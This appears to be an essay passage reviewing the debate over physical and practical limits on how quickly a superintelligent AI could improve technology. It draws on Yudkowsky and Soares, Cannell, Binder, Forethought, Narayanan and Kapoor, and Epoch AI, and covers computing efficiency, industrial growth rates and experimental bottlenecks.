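AI systems are themselves a technology with room to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superhuman AI. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times a second. Even if replacing one neuron signal took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a computer could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. This calculation covers only speed, not how to build such a mind or how much hardware it would need.

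In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. He says that the connections between neurons do analogue arithmetic, which needs far more energy than switching a single bit, and that sending signals around the brain uses more still. He thinks the brain is close to the limit for conventional computing. He also argues that living cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with nearly the least possible energy, so tiny artificial machines could not be much more efficient.

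Several readers answered that efficiency is the wrong measure, because an AI system can be much larger than a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient 100-megawatt data centre could do the work of 5 million brains. One reader compared birds with jet aircraft. Birds may fly further on the same energy, but jets are faster and carry passengers.

This reply is convincing, since a limit on efficiency does not limit total size. Similarly, even if tiny machines never used less energy than cells, they might reproduce much faster than factories do. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat living organisms as a guide to what advanced technology could do. Binder notes that the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, although they cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

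The AI researcher Tim Dettmers is more sceptical about computing. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues from what he calls "the physical reality of computation". Physical limits do make computing expensive, but the present kind of chip can probably still be improved a great deal.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to push its technology close to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they add that their case does not depend on exactly how close it gets. If they are right that a modest lead can be decisive, showing that some designs cannot improve much would barely weaken their warning.

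### Reaching a good design sooner

A superhuman designer could produce a better final design or reach the same design earlier. A theoretical limit restricts only how good the final design can be. For example, if designers search at random and performance has a fixed ceiling, a much faster designer can improve a nearly perfect technology only slightly, but it can reach that point long before its rivals.

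It could also build existing designs faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year "with no further breakthroughs required". Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output could first rise about tenfold with AI directing human labour. More productive workers would contribute a factor of two, better-run organisations three, and more manual workers another two. Robots might then double in number in about a year with present technology.

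These estimates are rough, but they show why a small gain factor does not imply a small advantage. A country that could build 1,000 ordinary power stations while its rival built 100 would have a large advantage even if its turbines were no more efficient.

Experiments and construction would slow such a designer down. Suppose a new turbine takes ten years to develop, seven for design and three for building and testing. A designer who thinks 10,000 times faster could finish the design in about six hours, but building and testing would still take three years. The whole project would be only 3.3 times faster, unless the designer also found a way to do fewer tests or run more of them at once.

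Grace makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, about 100,000 people took several years to build an atomic bomb. A large group of AI systems could do much more than one genius, but it would still need materials, factories and test results. Noah Smith adds on his blog, Noahpinion, that the amount of information in the available data limits what any intelligence can learn from it.

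Willems thinks the main bottlenecks are now large projects such as power grids, chip factories and data centres, which need heavy investment and face regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect similar delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to change the economy. They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most real-world cognitive tasks, and predict it will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

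Their view that speed rarely matters is less convincing for design. Mathematics needs few physical experiments, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, including the exponent of matrix multiplication. Turbines and solar panels will probably improve more slowly than proofs, because somebody has to build and test them.

Little is known about how much sooner AI could deliver a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely asked how hard specific inventions are. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, expects superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the machines they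 can use, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, Binder's study of solar power.

Estimates of this kind can identify a workable design long before anyone builds it. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, while gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later.
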